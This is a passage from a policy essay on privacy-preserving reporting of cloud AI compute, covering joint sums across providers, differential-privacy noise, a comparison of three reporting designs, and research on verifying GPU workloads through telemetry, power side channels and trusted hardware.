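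Providers could not protect the identifier just by hashing a company's registration number, because anyone could hash every number in the company register and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent this, but some organization would have to hold the key. If the key leaked, anyone who had it could match identifiers to companies in the same way.

The scheme would also need a minimum size, or every small startup would get an identifier. Suppose a customer is included in the joint sum once it has 1,000,000 TPP, about 63 H100s, at any one provider. A customer that stayed below this minimum everywhere would need at least 13 providers to pass the threshold. The minimum would slightly reduce privacy, because a provider that found one of its customers below the minimum on the list would learn that the customer rents more elsewhere.

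Competing providers have reason to prefer this method to sending one another customer data. Heim and colleagues warned that sharing details of clients' training runs could raise antitrust problems. With a joint sum, A never learns how much its customer buys from B.

### Totals for everyone else

Canada's app operated for months before it collected many of the statistics needed to evaluate it. A government could make the same mistake with compute reporting if it decided what to measure only after the scheme began. It would need to know from the start how many customers were just below the threshold and how many reports led to a useful inquiry. If many customers clustered just below 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold might be changing how they rented. Each additional statistic also needs a reason, or evaluation will gradually bring back the detailed records the scheme was meant to avoid.

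The apps' method of adding noise works poorly for small groups. Suppose 2,000 customers answer whether they have between 6,000,000 and 12,000,000 TPP, and 20 of them do. With Apple and Google's privacy setting, ε = 8, the count would typically be off by less than one, but the noise would hardly protect individual answers. With ε = 1, a much stronger guarantee, the noise would flip about 27 percent of answers. Even after correction, the count would typically be off by 43, more than twice the true count.

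The servers could instead add noise once, to the final count. That would give the same guarantee about the published number with a typical error of only one or two. However, customers would have to trust the servers to add the noise and keep the exact count secret.

Total capacity is harder to protect than the number of customers, because one customer below the threshold can contribute almost 12,000,000 TPP. To hide whether that customer is in the data with ε = 1, the servers would need to add noise with a typical size of about 17,000,000 TPP, or 1,070 H100s. That error is about 0.3 percent of the total in a country where such customers rent 5 billion TPP, but a third of the total where they rent 50 million. The second country would have to accept either a nearly useless figure or weaker privacy for its customers.

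### Three versions of the report

The table compares this scheme with a version that gives the government far more information, in which it keeps records on all customers, and one that gives it less, in which it never learns any names. The last two versions include the joint sum.

| | Standing customer records | Named crossings | Anonymous crossings plus totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority learns | Who every customer is, who owns it, and how much it rents and when | Which customers passed the threshold, and on what date | How many customers passed the threshold, and roughly how much everyone else rents |
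| The customer with 400 chips at each of two providers | Visible, if the authority links the two accounts | Named | Adds one to the count |
| What the authority can act on | Any customer, including one that becomes a suspect later | Customers above the threshold, whom it can question or require to get a license | Policy, such as where to set the threshold or whether to inspect providers |
| What a leak or demand for the authority's records would expose | Every customer's identity, and the size and timing of its projects | The names of large customers and the dates they crossed | Counts and totals, which could point to a company in a small market |

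Standing records would be most useful after an accident or attack. Heim and colleagues note that records can help investigators trace an AI system to its developer, who may have kept poor records or none. With named crossings, the authority would have no records on a developer that stayed below the threshold, but it could still ask the providers, whose files would show who had rented the chips.

Those files are the main limit on what data minimization can achieve here. Unlike the operator of a decentralized app, a cloud provider has detailed records under all three versions, and a court or the police could ask for them. The scheme can keep the government from building its own database and limit what leaks from the government, but it cannot give customers the protection that phone users had. A law could still limit who may demand the records and make providers delete daily readings early.

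The anonymous version exposes the least information, but an authority could not enforce a limit with it alone. The authority could ask providers to keep the names and release one when it had a specific reason, but that reason would have to come from a source other than the anonymous reports.

Naming the customer behind a crossing could also cause disputes between countries. European privacy law may prevent an American provider from reporting a French customer to the American government. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could instead report to the customer's own government, if it is an ally and agrees to share some information. The American government would then depend on the ally to follow up.

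### Checking the meter

The compute scheme needs assurance that a meter reading is real, just as the apps needed proof of a positive test. Invoices and audits can provide much of that assurance, but not when a developer runs its own data center, so researchers have looked for evidence in the chips themselves. Much of their work is on determining what a chip is doing. The basic scheme doesn't require this, but a rule that exempts certain uses would.

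The source that adds the least overhead is the readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these readings to distinguish training from other work without slowing the chip. Its data come from 152 different workloads, including 59 training jobs that the researchers disguised as other work.

However, the operator controls the equipment that produces these readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that an operator could fake them or replay old ones. They may also be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia states an accuracy of 5 percent for power readings on two old generations of chips, but none for the total-energy counter on its GA100.

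A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of faked readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 with a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the current in a wire. Using five-second recordings, its classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. The paper then tested each of four ways of disguising training against a detector hardened against the other three. The detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but less under the remaining one.

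Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, started from what the operator had declared. The detector was trained only on idling and ordinary model use, and it flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden in five ways. When training alternated with declared work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

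It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate separate detectors on 758 chips would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. Combining readings from chips that work on the same job should reduce that number. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The recent results are strong for tests on single chips, but they do not show that the method is ready for a data center with thousands. Someone would also have to attach the sensors and make sure nobody moved them.

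More detailed measurements can also reveal more than a regulator needs. Heim and colleagues cautioned that some technical data about a job could expose details of the customer's data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* calls the general problem bundling, meaning that sharing one piece of information often reveals others. A classifier could run inside the data center and release only its result, much as a phone released only a warning. An auditor would then need another way to check that the classifier was working.

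Another approach uses processors that contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about what it has run without revealing the code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of proving that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. It describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant hardware, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that using it for governance still requires research and development. Heim and colleagues also found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in working data centers.

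The signature on the statement depends on secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, so Nvidia would gain much of the power that Apple and Google had in 2020. It could decide what its chips can report, and a government that wanted a different measurement would need its cooperation. The American government has some leverage because it licenses Nvidia's exports. Most other governments would be closer to the position Britain was in when Apple refused to change the iPhone. Large cloud companies could gain similar influence if they designed the meters and the software for the joint sum.

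*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence. An outside checker sends the chip cryptographic puzzles and requests for data that should be in its memory, then times the replies. If the data are no longer there, for example, the reply takes longer. The checker doesn't have to trust the manufacturer's counters or software. But the researchers leave open how operators might adapt, how much private information the timings could leak, and whether the method would work on a large scale.
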